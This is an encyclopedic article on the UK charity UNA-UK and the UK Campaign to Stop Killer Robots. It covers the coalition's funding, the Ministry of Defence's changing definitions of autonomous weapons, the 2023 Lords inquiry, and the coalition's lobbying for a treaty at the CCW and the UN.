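# United Nations Association–UK and the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

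## UNA-UK and the coalition it coordinates

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines these weapons as triggered by the processing of sensor data rather than by a human command. Some have existed for years, within narrow limits on where and for how long they operate. Campaigners call them killer robots, while diplomats usually call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the UK campaign) is a coalition of British organisations that wants the government to support an international treaty on these weapons. United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a London charity that builds support for the United Nations in Britain, belongs to the coalition and has hired its coordinator.

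The coalition wants a treaty with two parts. In *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021), its steering committee asked the Defence Secretary to back a prohibition on systems that target people autonomously, and obligations to keep every other weapon under "meaningful human control". Under the campaign's standard, people must understand a weapon's likely effects in the setting where they use it, and must limit where, when and against what it operates. An earlier letter from the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) objected that the government's own account of human control focused too much on the early stages of research and development, and too little on specific battlefield decisions. On this view, careful design and testing would not be enough if a commander released the weapon over a wide area for an open-ended period.

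International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm. Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* argues that machines cannot make either judgement as humans do, whereas the government has held that existing law is sufficient. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the treaty body in Geneva where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. *Banning killer robots?* (2025), by the Joint Public Issues Team of three British churches, explains that the CCW decides by consensus, so a regulation needs the support of every member. There were still no binding rules in November 2026, after 13 years of UN talks by the count in Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026).

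The campaign fits UNA-UK's charitable objects, which include supporting the UN's work. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and in August of that year the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their joint call for bans and restrictions, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target and kill humans* (2026). UNA-UK's *Killer robots* argues that the British government's reliance on existing humanitarian law is at odds with UN guidance and overlooks how differently states interpret that law.

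### The charity

UNA-UK's *Candidate Pack* (2025), a brochure for applicants to be its chief executive, traces the organisation's present form to 1945, when it succeeded the League of Nations Union, the membership body that had promoted the League in Britain between the wars. UNA-UK set up its present company in October 2011 and obtained charitable status in February 2012. Despite its name, it is "completely independent of the UN" and takes no money from it, according to its recruitment notice *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is recruiting a Coalition Coordinator* (2024).

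Anyone can join UNA-UK for £10 a year, a price the board chose to remove financial barriers. UNA-UK has a network of local, school and university groups; the UNA Groups are legally separate and raise their own funds. Its monthly newsletter has more than 15,000 subscribers. Members provide little of its income. Subscriptions and donations together came to £50,260 in the latest year on record, according to UNA-UK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). If none of that were donations, it would equal about 5,000 subscriptions at £10 each.

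Grants matter far more, and in that year they fell away:

| UNA-UK's finances | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | £1,027,695 | £479,989 |
| of which grants | £624,492 | £231,139 |
| of which legacies | £161,975 | £35,907 |
| of which free legal advice, at its estimated value | £105,861 | £82,960 |
| Total expenditure | £865,796 | £818,148 |

Excluding the legal advice donated by the law firm Baker McKenzie, UNA-UK's income for 2024–25 was about £397,000. The Charity Commission's register entry, *United Nations Association*, lists the same income but a lower expenditure, £732,307. UNA-UK attributes the fall in income to the end of several large grants, including one from the Open Society Foundation, and to making very few new applications during a change of leadership. It reported a deficit of £330,571 and forecast another for the following year. Its reserves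 were £2.59 million, but more than half of that was the lease on its offices in Whitehall Court. It had £576,445 in general funds that it could spend freely, enough to cover about 14 months of staff costs.

The leadership is nearly all new. Ian Martin became chair in December 2024, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees United Nations Association*, which includes a trustee appointed a year after him, still lists him in that post. Jane Kinninmont became chief executive in June 2025, after nearly a year under an interim head. She had previously worked on conflict resolution and nuclear disarmament at The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women. She credits UNA-UK with "fantastic work" on single issues, including autonomous weapons, but wants it to argue more strongly for international cooperation in general. Her strategy for 2026–30 is meant to tie the separate campaigns together through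 that broader argument. UNA-UK plans to continue the campaigns that have funding and to seek renewals where it can.

### From the London launch to a British coalition

UNA-UK had lobbied for disarmament for decades before the campaign against killer robots began, and it still works on nuclear weapons. The new campaign's experience with landmines and cluster munitions came mainly from other organisations. When the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) launched in London in April 2013, its first coordinator, Human Rights Watch, pointed out that several members had been central to the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

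The organisers took both their method and some of their people from those campaigns. *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) describes the method as a partnership between civil society, like-minded governments and the public, including victims of the weapons. These partnerships had produced treaties that stigmatised the weapons enough to change behaviour, even though some major military powers never joined. Landmines had already left victims who could speak for a ban, whereas the 2013 campaign wanted states to act before fully autonomous weapons existed. Human Rights Watch argued that investment and new military doctrine would otherwise make a ban impossible.

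Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, and Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, stood outside Parliament with a life-size talking robot for the campaign's launch. Article 36, a pressure group that works on weapons control, was the most prominent British organisation in the coverage. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* called the campaign Article 36's own and reported its demand that the government categorically rule out investing in the development of autonomous weapons. UNA-UK describes itself as a founding member of the global campaign, but Conor Fortune's account of the launch does not mention UNA-UK.

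In 2013 the call was for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. UNA-UK's *Campaign to stop killer robots* still uses that wording and includes a request that every state declare a national moratorium. The global campaign, which has more than 300 member organisations, now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. The UK campaign's two-part proposal also combines prohibition with regulation.

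The British coalition has existed as a separate body with a coordinator since about 2020. Seven years earlier, Human Rights Watch spoke only of building a network of contacts in the United Kingdom and other countries. In an advertisement of February 2024, UNA-UK credited the groundwork of previous coordinators and members "over the past four years". Maiara Folly was coordinator by November 2020, when she signed the coalition's letter to the Defence Secretary from UNA-UK's address. Representatives of ten organisations signed with her, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Campaign Against Arms Trade, Saferworld and Scientists for Global Responsibility. Amnesty student representatives from six universities added their support.

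Amnesty International UK put the coalition's membership at 15 organisations in 2020. UNA-UK reported that five more joined in the year to June 2025 but gave no new total. The coalition's current size is uncertain because others may have joined or left in between.

Five members signed the December 2021 letter on behalf of the steering committee: UNA-UK, Article 36, Amnesty International UK, Drone Wars UK (which researches armed drones and military AI) and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF UK). At that time the coalition said it worked in four areas: universities, Parliament, the technology industry and finance. By 2024 it had two main workstreams, political and technological, and the whole coalition and its working groups met online every month.

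The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the "UK chapter" of the global campaign, as UNA-UK put it in 2023. The two overlap without being the same. British organisations can belong to both coalitions in their own right. UNA-UK does, and so does Drone Wars UK, which calls itself a founder member of each in *Killer Robots Are Coming Unless We Act Now!*

### What a coordinator costs, and what the members supply

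The 2024 advertisement shows how small the central operation is. UNA-UK offered a part-time consultant £16,800 for at least 48 days' work from April to the end of the year, or at most £350 a day. The money came from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker grant-maker. UNA-UK also described the work as averaging roughly two days a week, which does not quite fit, because that would be nearly 80 days over nine months, at about £215 a day. The consultant would have a limited expenses budget and could use a desk at UNA-UK's offices.

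For this fee the coordinator was to convene the coalition's meetings and keep their records, recruit new members, build relations with the main political parties before the general election, handle press work and social media, organise public events and report to funders. Recruitment mattered because the coalition thought it had too few technology workers, academics and people from groups that suffer discrimination through AI. UNA-UK was to issue the contract, but WILPF UK and Drone Wars UK each had a representative on the interview panel.

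Forty-eight or even eighty days leave little time for original research or for following negotiations abroad. Members and partners do much of this work. Drone Wars UK published studies of British military autonomy in 2018, 2021 and 2022. Amnesty International UK asked its student groups to press universities for a public commitment not to help develop killer robots, and gave them a toolkit for doing so. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 represented the UK coalition when states met at the UN in New York in May 2025. Tim Street of British Pugwash, which is part of an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, led the research for a new edition of the coalition's 2022 report on universities, using freedom of information requests and interviews.

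Funding grew somewhat after 2024. In December 2024 the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust awarded £82,500 for policy, research and advocacy over eighteen months from January 2025. That averages £55,000 a year, about a fifteenth of UNA-UK's total spending in 2024–25. The global campaign added $5,000 for the work on universities. UNA-UK reports that in-person strategy days and knowledge-sharing events have made member organisations much more active. If so, this may matter more than the extra funding, given how much of the work member organisations do.

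This arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to assign credit. UNA-UK's annual report presents the campaign as one of the charity's three thematic workstreams, and lists under it the New York trip by Article 36's representative and the research by British Pugwash alongside meetings with MPs. UNA-UK provides the contract, an office address and the annual accounts. It also runs the secretariat of the all-party parliamentary group on the UN, which helps with access to Westminster. The weapons expertise comes largely from other coalition members.

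It is less clear who coordinates the campaign now. UNA-UK wrote in 2022 that it provided the coordinator, and its last explicit statement that it "hosts the co-ordinator" accompanied an article by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about a parliamentary roundtable on 4 February 2025. Andy Bailey spoke for the campaign at another roundtable that July, but UNA-UK introduced him only as a member of the campaign's "UK arm". UNA-UK's trustees still reported the campaign as part of its programme when they approved the accounts on 1 October 2025. The Rowntree grant was due to run out at the end of June 2026. Neither UNA-UK nor the coalition appears to have said publicly whether the trust renewed it, or who has held the coordinator's post since.

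## The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

For years British governments have assured Parliament that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The scope of that assurance depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Since 2017 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has changed how it explains the phrase while repeating the assurance almost word for word.

### The 2017 threshold

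In 2017 the MOD published doctrine on unmanned aircraft that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent". Under this definition, a weapon that could find and strike a target unaided would not count as autonomous unless it could also understand what its commander wanted to achieve and choose how to do it.

In a September 2018 briefing, UNA-UK objected that the threshold was too high because the MOD could adopt a highly controversial degree of autonomy long before a weapon met the definition. Some existing weapons were already autonomous under the broader definitions used elsewhere. The international relations scholar Enemark later told a Lords inquiry, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, that the British wording seemed to cover only systems controlled by some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. The assurance therefore constrained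 the MOD very little, since nobody yet knew how to build the weapons it ruled out.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had already criticised the definition in April 2018, calling it "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee warned that Britain could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", Airforce Technology reported. The peers wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording, and gave the government until December. In *Lords AI committee*, Article 36 welcomed the attention to human control and urged ministers to appoint a diverse panel.

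The government replied in June that it had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system". It still regarded existing humanitarian law as sufficient, and a minister had said the previous November that states should agree on a common definition at the CCW. UNA-UK thought this incoherent at best, because the government was asking for a common definition while keeping one that few others shared.

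Not all campaigners wanted Britain to adopt a new definition quickly. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) described a subtle shift in official language, towards weighing the role of AI against direct human control, and said it was "probably prudent" for Britain not to rush. UNA-UK also saw a possible softening that August, when British diplomats circulated a paper in Geneva on the elements of human control. The government's later policy developed from this approach.

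### From machine intelligence to human involvement

The government's spending plans reopened the question in March 2021. The Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy and its companion defence paper promised at least £6.6 billion for military research over four years and described a future air force with swarming drones. A few months earlier, the head of the armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, had suggested that an army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

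In *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021), the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether official policy had changed. The MOD had said that it would not develop systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command and control. The coalition feared that the armed forces could relatively easily arm many of the new systems and let them operate beyond human control. It asked the MOD to consult widely before publishing its AI strategy.

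Ministers changed the policy that November without sharpening the definition. They adopted the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement", which the campaign found more ambiguous than the previous policy. Lord Coaker, speaking from Labour's front bench, asked for an unequivocal commitment to human oversight at all times. According to UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots*, peers also used the campaign's analysis to challenge the new position when they debated an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, withdrew the amendment, and the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society. Relations remained cordial, and in the steering committee's letter that December, Cole, Donaldson and colleagues acknowledged significant overlaps between their aims and the government's.

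The MOD set out its reasoning in June 2022, when it published its Defence AI Strategy and a companion policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper does not define an autonomous weapon, but the MOD requires context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People may supervise the weapon as it operates or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand.

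The MOD had practical reasons for leaving the amount of human involvement open. A warship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than any person could react, so a rule requiring live supervision in every case would hamper it. The MOD also expected states to struggle to agree on what full or partial autonomy meant, and thought that technology would soon overtake limits drawn up in advance. It preferred to decide the degree of control case by case, through its ordinary legal and safety reviews.

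The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded in *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. It was glad that the phrase "higher level command intent" had been dropped, because it thought the phrase had drawn attention to science fiction and away from weapons close to production. It also welcomed the MOD's acceptance that some systems would be unacceptable, and that ethics as well as law should help to decide which.

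The coalition complained that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". The MOD had not mentioned limits on how long a weapon might operate or over how wide an area. It also had not required users to understand the weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, so that they would know what else might trigger one by mistake. The coalition found no MOD position on machines that identify people and fire on them automatically.

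It also objected to the process, because the MOD had held no public consultation. Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, sat on the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, but the MOD said the panel had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

That summer, in parliamentary questions HL2031 and HL2032, the Bishop of Oxford asked whether weapons would remain under human supervision whenever someone decided to take a life, and how the government had assessed the ethical problems of autonomous weapons that target people. Ministers did not assure him that weapons would remain under such supervision, or describe any assessment. They repeated that people could exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters, and gave missile defence as an example.

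In question HL2086, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Lord Clement-Jones asked what guidance would be given to officers on which weapons and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie answered that the MOD was still exploring how to elaborate the concept, and that the results of its legal reviews of new weapons would inform instructions for their use. The campaign pointed out that these reviews are not open to outsiders.

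In its analysis of the answers, UNA-UK accepted that limits set in advance could also count as meaningful human control, including for missile defence, so the campaign did not insist on live supervision in every case. By the autumn of 2022, the campaign and the government therefore agreed on more than their public exchanges suggested, but they differed over whether the government should specify the limits.

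Another ministerial answer, on Parallel Parliament, shows that the government's denial was limited to "fully" autonomous weapons. The government repeated that it had no fully autonomous weapons, but in the same reply promised meaningful human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

### One weapon, three tests

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel Aerospace Industries makes one called the Harop, which the company says "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". Suppose it can do all of this alone, but an operator can also watch and approve the final strike. In 2018 UNA-UK used the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, which is in the table with the MOD's two positions.

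| Wording | What matters | Harop hunting alone | Harop with an operator approving the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD doctrine, 2017 | Whether the machine understands higher-level intent | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Red Cross definition | Whether the weapon can select and attack without human intervention | Autonomous | Still autonomous, because it could have attacked alone |
| MOD policy, 2022 | Whether human involvement suits the context | Acceptable in some settings and not in others | Has live supervision, one of the forms of control the MOD accepts |

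Under the 2017 doctrine, the Harop would not count as an autonomous weapon, because however well the missile recognises a radar, it does not understand why its commander wants the radar destroyed. UNA-UK had complained about this gap.

The Red Cross definition easily covers this weapon, though a commander might find it too broad. Read literally, the word "can" includes a weapon because of what it is able to do, even on a mission where an operator makes the final decision. This does not necessarily make the weapon unlawful, because a definition only determines which weapons a rule might apply to.

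Under the 2022 policy, whether the Harop is under sufficient control depends on the mission. If a navy released it over open sea for twenty minutes to look for the radar of one class of warship, the MOD could reasonably regard those limits as sufficient control. If an army released it over a city for six hours to look for vehicles, the MOD might well decide that control was insufficient. The policy sets no maximum duration or area, so an outsider could not predict the MOD's decision in cases between these two. The campaign would want to know much the same facts about each mission, but it would also rule out the weapon entirely if its target profile were a human being, a case the 2022 policy does not address.

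### The Lords inquiry of 2023

In December 2022 the Lords agreed to hold an inquiry into AI in weapon systems, which their Liaison Committee chose from twenty proposals for special one-year inquiries. Lord Clement-Jones had suggested the topic, and UNA-UK said it was delighted with the choice. The new committee, chaired by the crossbencher Lord Lisvane, heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023).

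The UK campaign submitted written evidence in its own name. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* quotes the campaign's recommendation that Britain take part in "any and all international processes and fora" on regulating autonomous weapons. UNA-UK had looked forward to contributing but does not appear to have made a separate submission.

Other evidence came from people close to the campaign who were not speaking for the coalition:

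- Two member organisations wrote separately. Peter Burt did so for Drone Wars UK, in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, and Elizabeth Minor for Article 36.
- Verity Coyle told the committee, in a UK Parliament transcript, that she worked for Amnesty International's international secretariat. The British coalition's member is Amnesty International UK.
- Richard Moyes appeared for Article 36 on 8 June and explained, as the UK Parliament transcript records, that he also coordinated the global campaign.
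- Taniel Yusef gave evidence on 29 June as a Cambridge researcher. Nine months earlier, before the all-party parliamentary group on AI, Yusef had represented the UK campaign as its tech developers coordinator, according to the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022).
- Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had been asked to work on the American military's Project Maven while at Google, spoke in the same UK Parliament session. She said that she had worked a lot with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

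Article 36's submission offered the most detailed alternative to the MOD's approach. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Minor (2023) defined autonomous weapons by their reliance on sensors, much as Human Rights Watch does, and then listed questions that the government could answer without adopting any definition. Minor asked whether the government would accept a weapon that picks out people by their biometrics, or by apparent race, sex or age, and whether it would accept one whose target profile changes after launch without a human certifying the change. Minor also asked whether users should set the number of strikes that a system can make in a single attack.

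Minor also pointed out that Britain had already agreed to a definition in March 2023, in a joint paper for the CCW with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The paper used the familiar definition but added that the force must be lethal. She thought the wording broadly right apart from that condition, since any weapon can kill and lethality therefore does not distinguish one kind from another.

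UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) reports that the MOD told the inquiry an "overly narrow definition could become quickly outdated" and might hold back international discussions. Noam Lubell, a law professor, offered some independent support for avoiding the argument over definitions. He told the peers on 23 March, according to UK Parliament's transcript, that he would rather have principles and rules for whatever systems armed forces use. He noted that some of the dangers arise before the weapon acts, for instance when software identifies an object as a target, and that a definition of weapons may not cover that stage.

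The committee was unpersuaded, and in December 2023 it recommended that the government adopt two operational definitions. Its definition of "fully" autonomous weapons was almost word for word the one in the Geneva paper. It defined "partially" autonomous weapons as those with varying degrees of autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement. The peers also asked the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, above all when selecting and attacking targets. They conceded that a minimum level of control would be hard to set, because it depends on the operator's training, the system's transparency, and where and for how long the system operates.

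The government rejected the definitions in February 2024, arguing in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that humanitarian law already prohibited the outcomes that worried the committee. It also gave a political reason. Many participants in the debate wanted any official definition to be the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which the government saw as a threat to British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It expected hostile states to use legal instruments to restrain others while building irresponsible weapons themselves.

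Another objection was technical. The committee's definition concerned what a system could do in one part of its life, regardless of the controls people had placed on it, so a weapon that its users never allowed to act autonomously might still fall under a ban. This fairly describes the Harop when an operator approves the strike. It is a less persuasive reason for rejecting the definition, because the committee wanted to prohibit only weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Britain had also accepted nearly the same words eleven months earlier, in a paper whose proposed prohibitions rested on that law. The government's real concern seems to have been what other states and campaigners would do with an official British definition.

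The government mostly agreed with the committee on human control. It promised meaningful human control through context-appropriate involvement, which people would exercise in testing and training before use, in setting parameters and monitoring performance during use, and in investigations afterwards. It said an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a complex urban environment. It also agreed that operators need proper training, though not an engineer's knowledge of the system. These commitments went further than the 2022 paper but still set no maximum duration or area, and no rule on targeting people.

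When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Browne argued that the government's reliance on NATO's definition of "autonomous" was not enough (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Computer Weekly reported that peers were divided over the report, with some wanting much greater caution and others wanting less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

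### Policy since the refusal

Britain does not appear to have adopted an official definition of an autonomous weapon since then. In a 2024 submission to the UN, however, the UK Government described a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility. That makes the old assurance nearly circular, because the MOD decides how much involvement a context requires, and a weapon is fully autonomous only if it has less. Humanitarian law limits the MOD's discretion, but outsiders cannot see the weapons reviews in which it applies that law.

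The MOD published its detailed rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises their standard as "appropriate human oversight" and compares it with the American one, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both standards depend heavily on how "appropriate" is interpreted. UNA-UK reported that panellists at a Westminster roundtable in July 2025 agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said that in modern forces the decision to attack may be spread across software on the weapon and data processing in the cloud, which makes it hard to say where one autonomous system ends and another begins.

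The MOD has since used a far lower threshold for regulating the testing and use of uncrewed systems. When it opened a review of safety and operational regulations in February 2026, it described autonomous systems as those that can sense, decide and act with "some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026). The Harop would easily qualify, as would many unarmed drones. This description does not settle which weapons are acceptable, but it shows that the MOD can work with a broad description of autonomy when no weapons treaty is at stake.

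On 30 June 2026, the government published a Defence Investment Plan with more than £5 billion for drones. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) reports that the plan foresees at least some weapons making targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike, and presents this as a break with the past. The plan is plainer on this point than earlier statements, but the 2022 policy had already allowed people to exercise control through limits set in advance. The difference is that the MOD now has money and programmes for such weapons, including, according to MiGFlug, up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly with the Army's Apache helicopters by 2030.

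A change of prime minister that summer, from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham, did not slow these plans. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new government has "doubled down" on military AI. In October, the Foreign Office was asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate it. In its answer, published as *Armed Conflict* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Foreign Office promised "safe, legal and ethical" use and listed its work at the UN and NATO, but did not mention definitions or the level of human control. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises a further problem, the MOD's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, it will be hard to check afterwards whether the human involvement in a strike was appropriate.

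## Lobbying for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for UN governance of AI

The government said it refused to define autonomous weapons partly because campaigners would use the definition as the starting point for a treaty. The campaigners have wanted a treaty from the beginning, though not always the same one.

### From a ban to a ban with rules

In September 2018 UNA-UK wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It based its legal case on the judgements that humanitarian law requires people to make in combat. Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on their behaviour. A fighter may have just surrendered, for example, or a person who looks like an irregular combatant may be a civilian. UNA-UK doubted that machines could make such judgements, and feared that engineers would build weapons that could kill long before they built any that could judge whether to kill.

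It also feared that after an unlawful strike, the people who deployed the weapon, wrote its software and supplied its data might all blame one another, or the machine, and escape justice. Commanders might give robots tasks they would hesitate to carry out themselves. As a precedent for acting early, UNA-UK cited the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had fully developed the technology.

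UNA-UK said it was "unclear" how far a machine could make such judgements, but still based its case for a ban partly on the weapons' "apparent inability" to comply with the law. If that inability is only a limit of present technology, better software will weaken the case for a permanent ban.

This problem affected the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' letter of 3 December 2021 less. The coalition repeated the legal argument but put more weight on a "moral red line" against reducing people to objects for machines to sense and kill. That objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The coalition applied it to police forces as well as armies.

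By then the coalition had replaced the general ban with its two-part proposal, which would prohibit only weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has since called for similar bans on weapons that target people by design or in practice, and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

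The coalition wanted to stop the development of systems "capable of" targeting humans autonomously. Read literally, this broad wording would include a drone that can recognise both tanks and soldiers, even if its users only ever send it after tanks. The government's complaint about definitions that ignore the controls people place on a weapon is partly justified here.

### The government's case and the replies

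In 2022 the Bishop of Oxford asked the government, in question HL2033, whether it would support a treaty that combined prohibitions and regulations. The government said it would not, because humanitarian law already provided a "framework for regulation". It also argued that, since states had not agreed on definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which would affect "legitimate research" on AI and autonomous technologies. The coalition reported and answered these arguments in UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*.

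In 2024 the UK government set out the legal argument at greater length in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. It argued that the law had no gap for a treaty to fill, because humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever the technology. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and Article 82 obliges them to provide commanders with legal advisers. The government said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, so the operators and commanders who use an autonomous weapon remain accountable for what it does. It also expected autonomy to improve compliance with the law in some cases, by giving commanders better evidence and allowing more timely decisions. Instead of a treaty, it proposed an authoritative statement of how existing law applies,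 along with norms and technical standards.

This is a serious but incomplete answer to UNA-UK's worry about impunity. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who released a properly tested weapon that then mistook a crowd for a military unit might be accountable in the chain of command without having committed a crime.

The government and the coalition disagree less about what the law says on weapons that target people than about whether to change it. The coalition replied that it was "not enough" for the government to say that humanitarian law does not yet prohibit such weapons. The coalition wants a prohibition that the present law does not contain, so the government can be right that the law covers these weapons and still not have answered the moral objection.

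The coalition has the stronger argument about undefined systems. It called the government's phrase a mischaracterisation, because the purpose of negotiations would be to agree on definitions and rules. A state that joins negotiations does not have to sign the result. The government's objection has also been much weaker since 4 September 2026, when the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that included an agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Britain welcomed the report.

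The government told a Lords committee that it wanted a new domestic law on remotely piloted and autonomous vessels so that "regulatory hurdles" would not slow innovation. The coalition called this "wholly at odds" with the claim that a treaty on autonomous weapons would harm research.

The comparison shows that the government does not regard new law as inherently bad for innovation, but that is only part of what the coalition wanted to prove. The law on ships was meant to remove obstacles to a technology that ministers wanted in use, whereas a weapons treaty would ban some products. The comparison better fits the half of the proposed treaty that would regulate products rather than ban them. Lord Browne told the Lords in May 2022 that industry needed the guidance that international rules would give it.

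The government's remaining argument is that the CCW's consensus rule is "crucial" because any new rules must apply to all the countries developing autonomous weapons, so those countries must help to negotiate them. A treaty without Russia would restrain Britain but not Russia. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, similarly said in a written answer of November 2025, available on Parallel Parliament, that the CCW's conclusions will have the most effect because the forum is inclusive, expert and based on consensus.

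British policy on other weapons weakens this argument. In a working paper for the CCW that same month, the UK government (2025) described the Mine Ban Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a "crucial part" of humanitarian disarmament, and promised to keep urging states to join. Governments negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and Russia and the United States have joined neither. The UK government also said that the CCW's own, weaker protocol on landmines had become more relevant because more states would soon have only its rules to follow. On landmines, Britain supports both a strict treaty among willing states and a weaker rule that binds more of the major powers, but it has not explained why autonomous weapons could not have both.

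### A veto in Geneva, a majority in New York

The CCW's consensus rule lets one state block a proposal that all the others support. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* describes how this worked in August 2018, when 88 states met in Geneva. Most wanted to move towards negotiations, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed any new treaty or political declaration. At 1.15 in the morning, after the five scheduled days had ended, the meeting approved a report whose only recommendation was to keep exploring "options for an outcome".

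Britain was not one of the five, but it told the meeting that it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate". UNA-UK noticed that British diplomats had not repeated their outright rejection of a ban, which they had sent that spring in reply to a joint letter.

In November 2021 Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers to let British diplomats support negotiations at the next CCW meeting. According to the House of Lords record, the minister replied that it was difficult to agree on a definition. The meeting ended in December without a recommendation on future work. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was harsher than it had been three years earlier, and named Britain, the United States, India and Russia among the states that had used the consensus rule to block progress.

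States can approve resolutions by majority vote in the UN General Assembly and in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A resolution does not create a treaty, but a majority can use one to start negotiations that no single government can prevent. The British government emphasises the drawback that the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

Campaigners turned to the Assembly while still supporting the CCW talks in Geneva. In its 2021 letter, the coalition asked Britain to support negotiations in the CCW and to pursue a treaty with other states whatever the CCW decided. By July 2024, Article 36 clearly preferred the Assembly. In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) urged the incoming Labour government to back negotiations there because Russia was "effectively vetoing" progress in the CCW. Minor argued that a treaty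 among willing states could still influence the calculations of those that stayed out.

In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, under which the Secretary-General collected governments' views. Britain argued in its submission that the CCW was the right place for the discussion. In May 2025, when states met at the UN in New York, Britain helped to lead a joint statement calling the CCW the "best chance" of an outcome. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes this as an attempt to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva.

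Four months later, Britain had a chance to support negotiations in the CCW, the forum it preferred. Since 2024 the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group had been revising a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible agreement. At the group's session in September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a "sufficient basis" for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 42 included France, Germany, fourteen other NATO members and Pakistan, but not Britain.

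Article 36 pointed out that the draft lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the campaign wanted, and did not expect this to change soon. It still thought a text requiring human judgement and control was worth negotiating. Supporting the draft meant putting one half of the coalition's proposed treaty ahead of the other, at least for a time.

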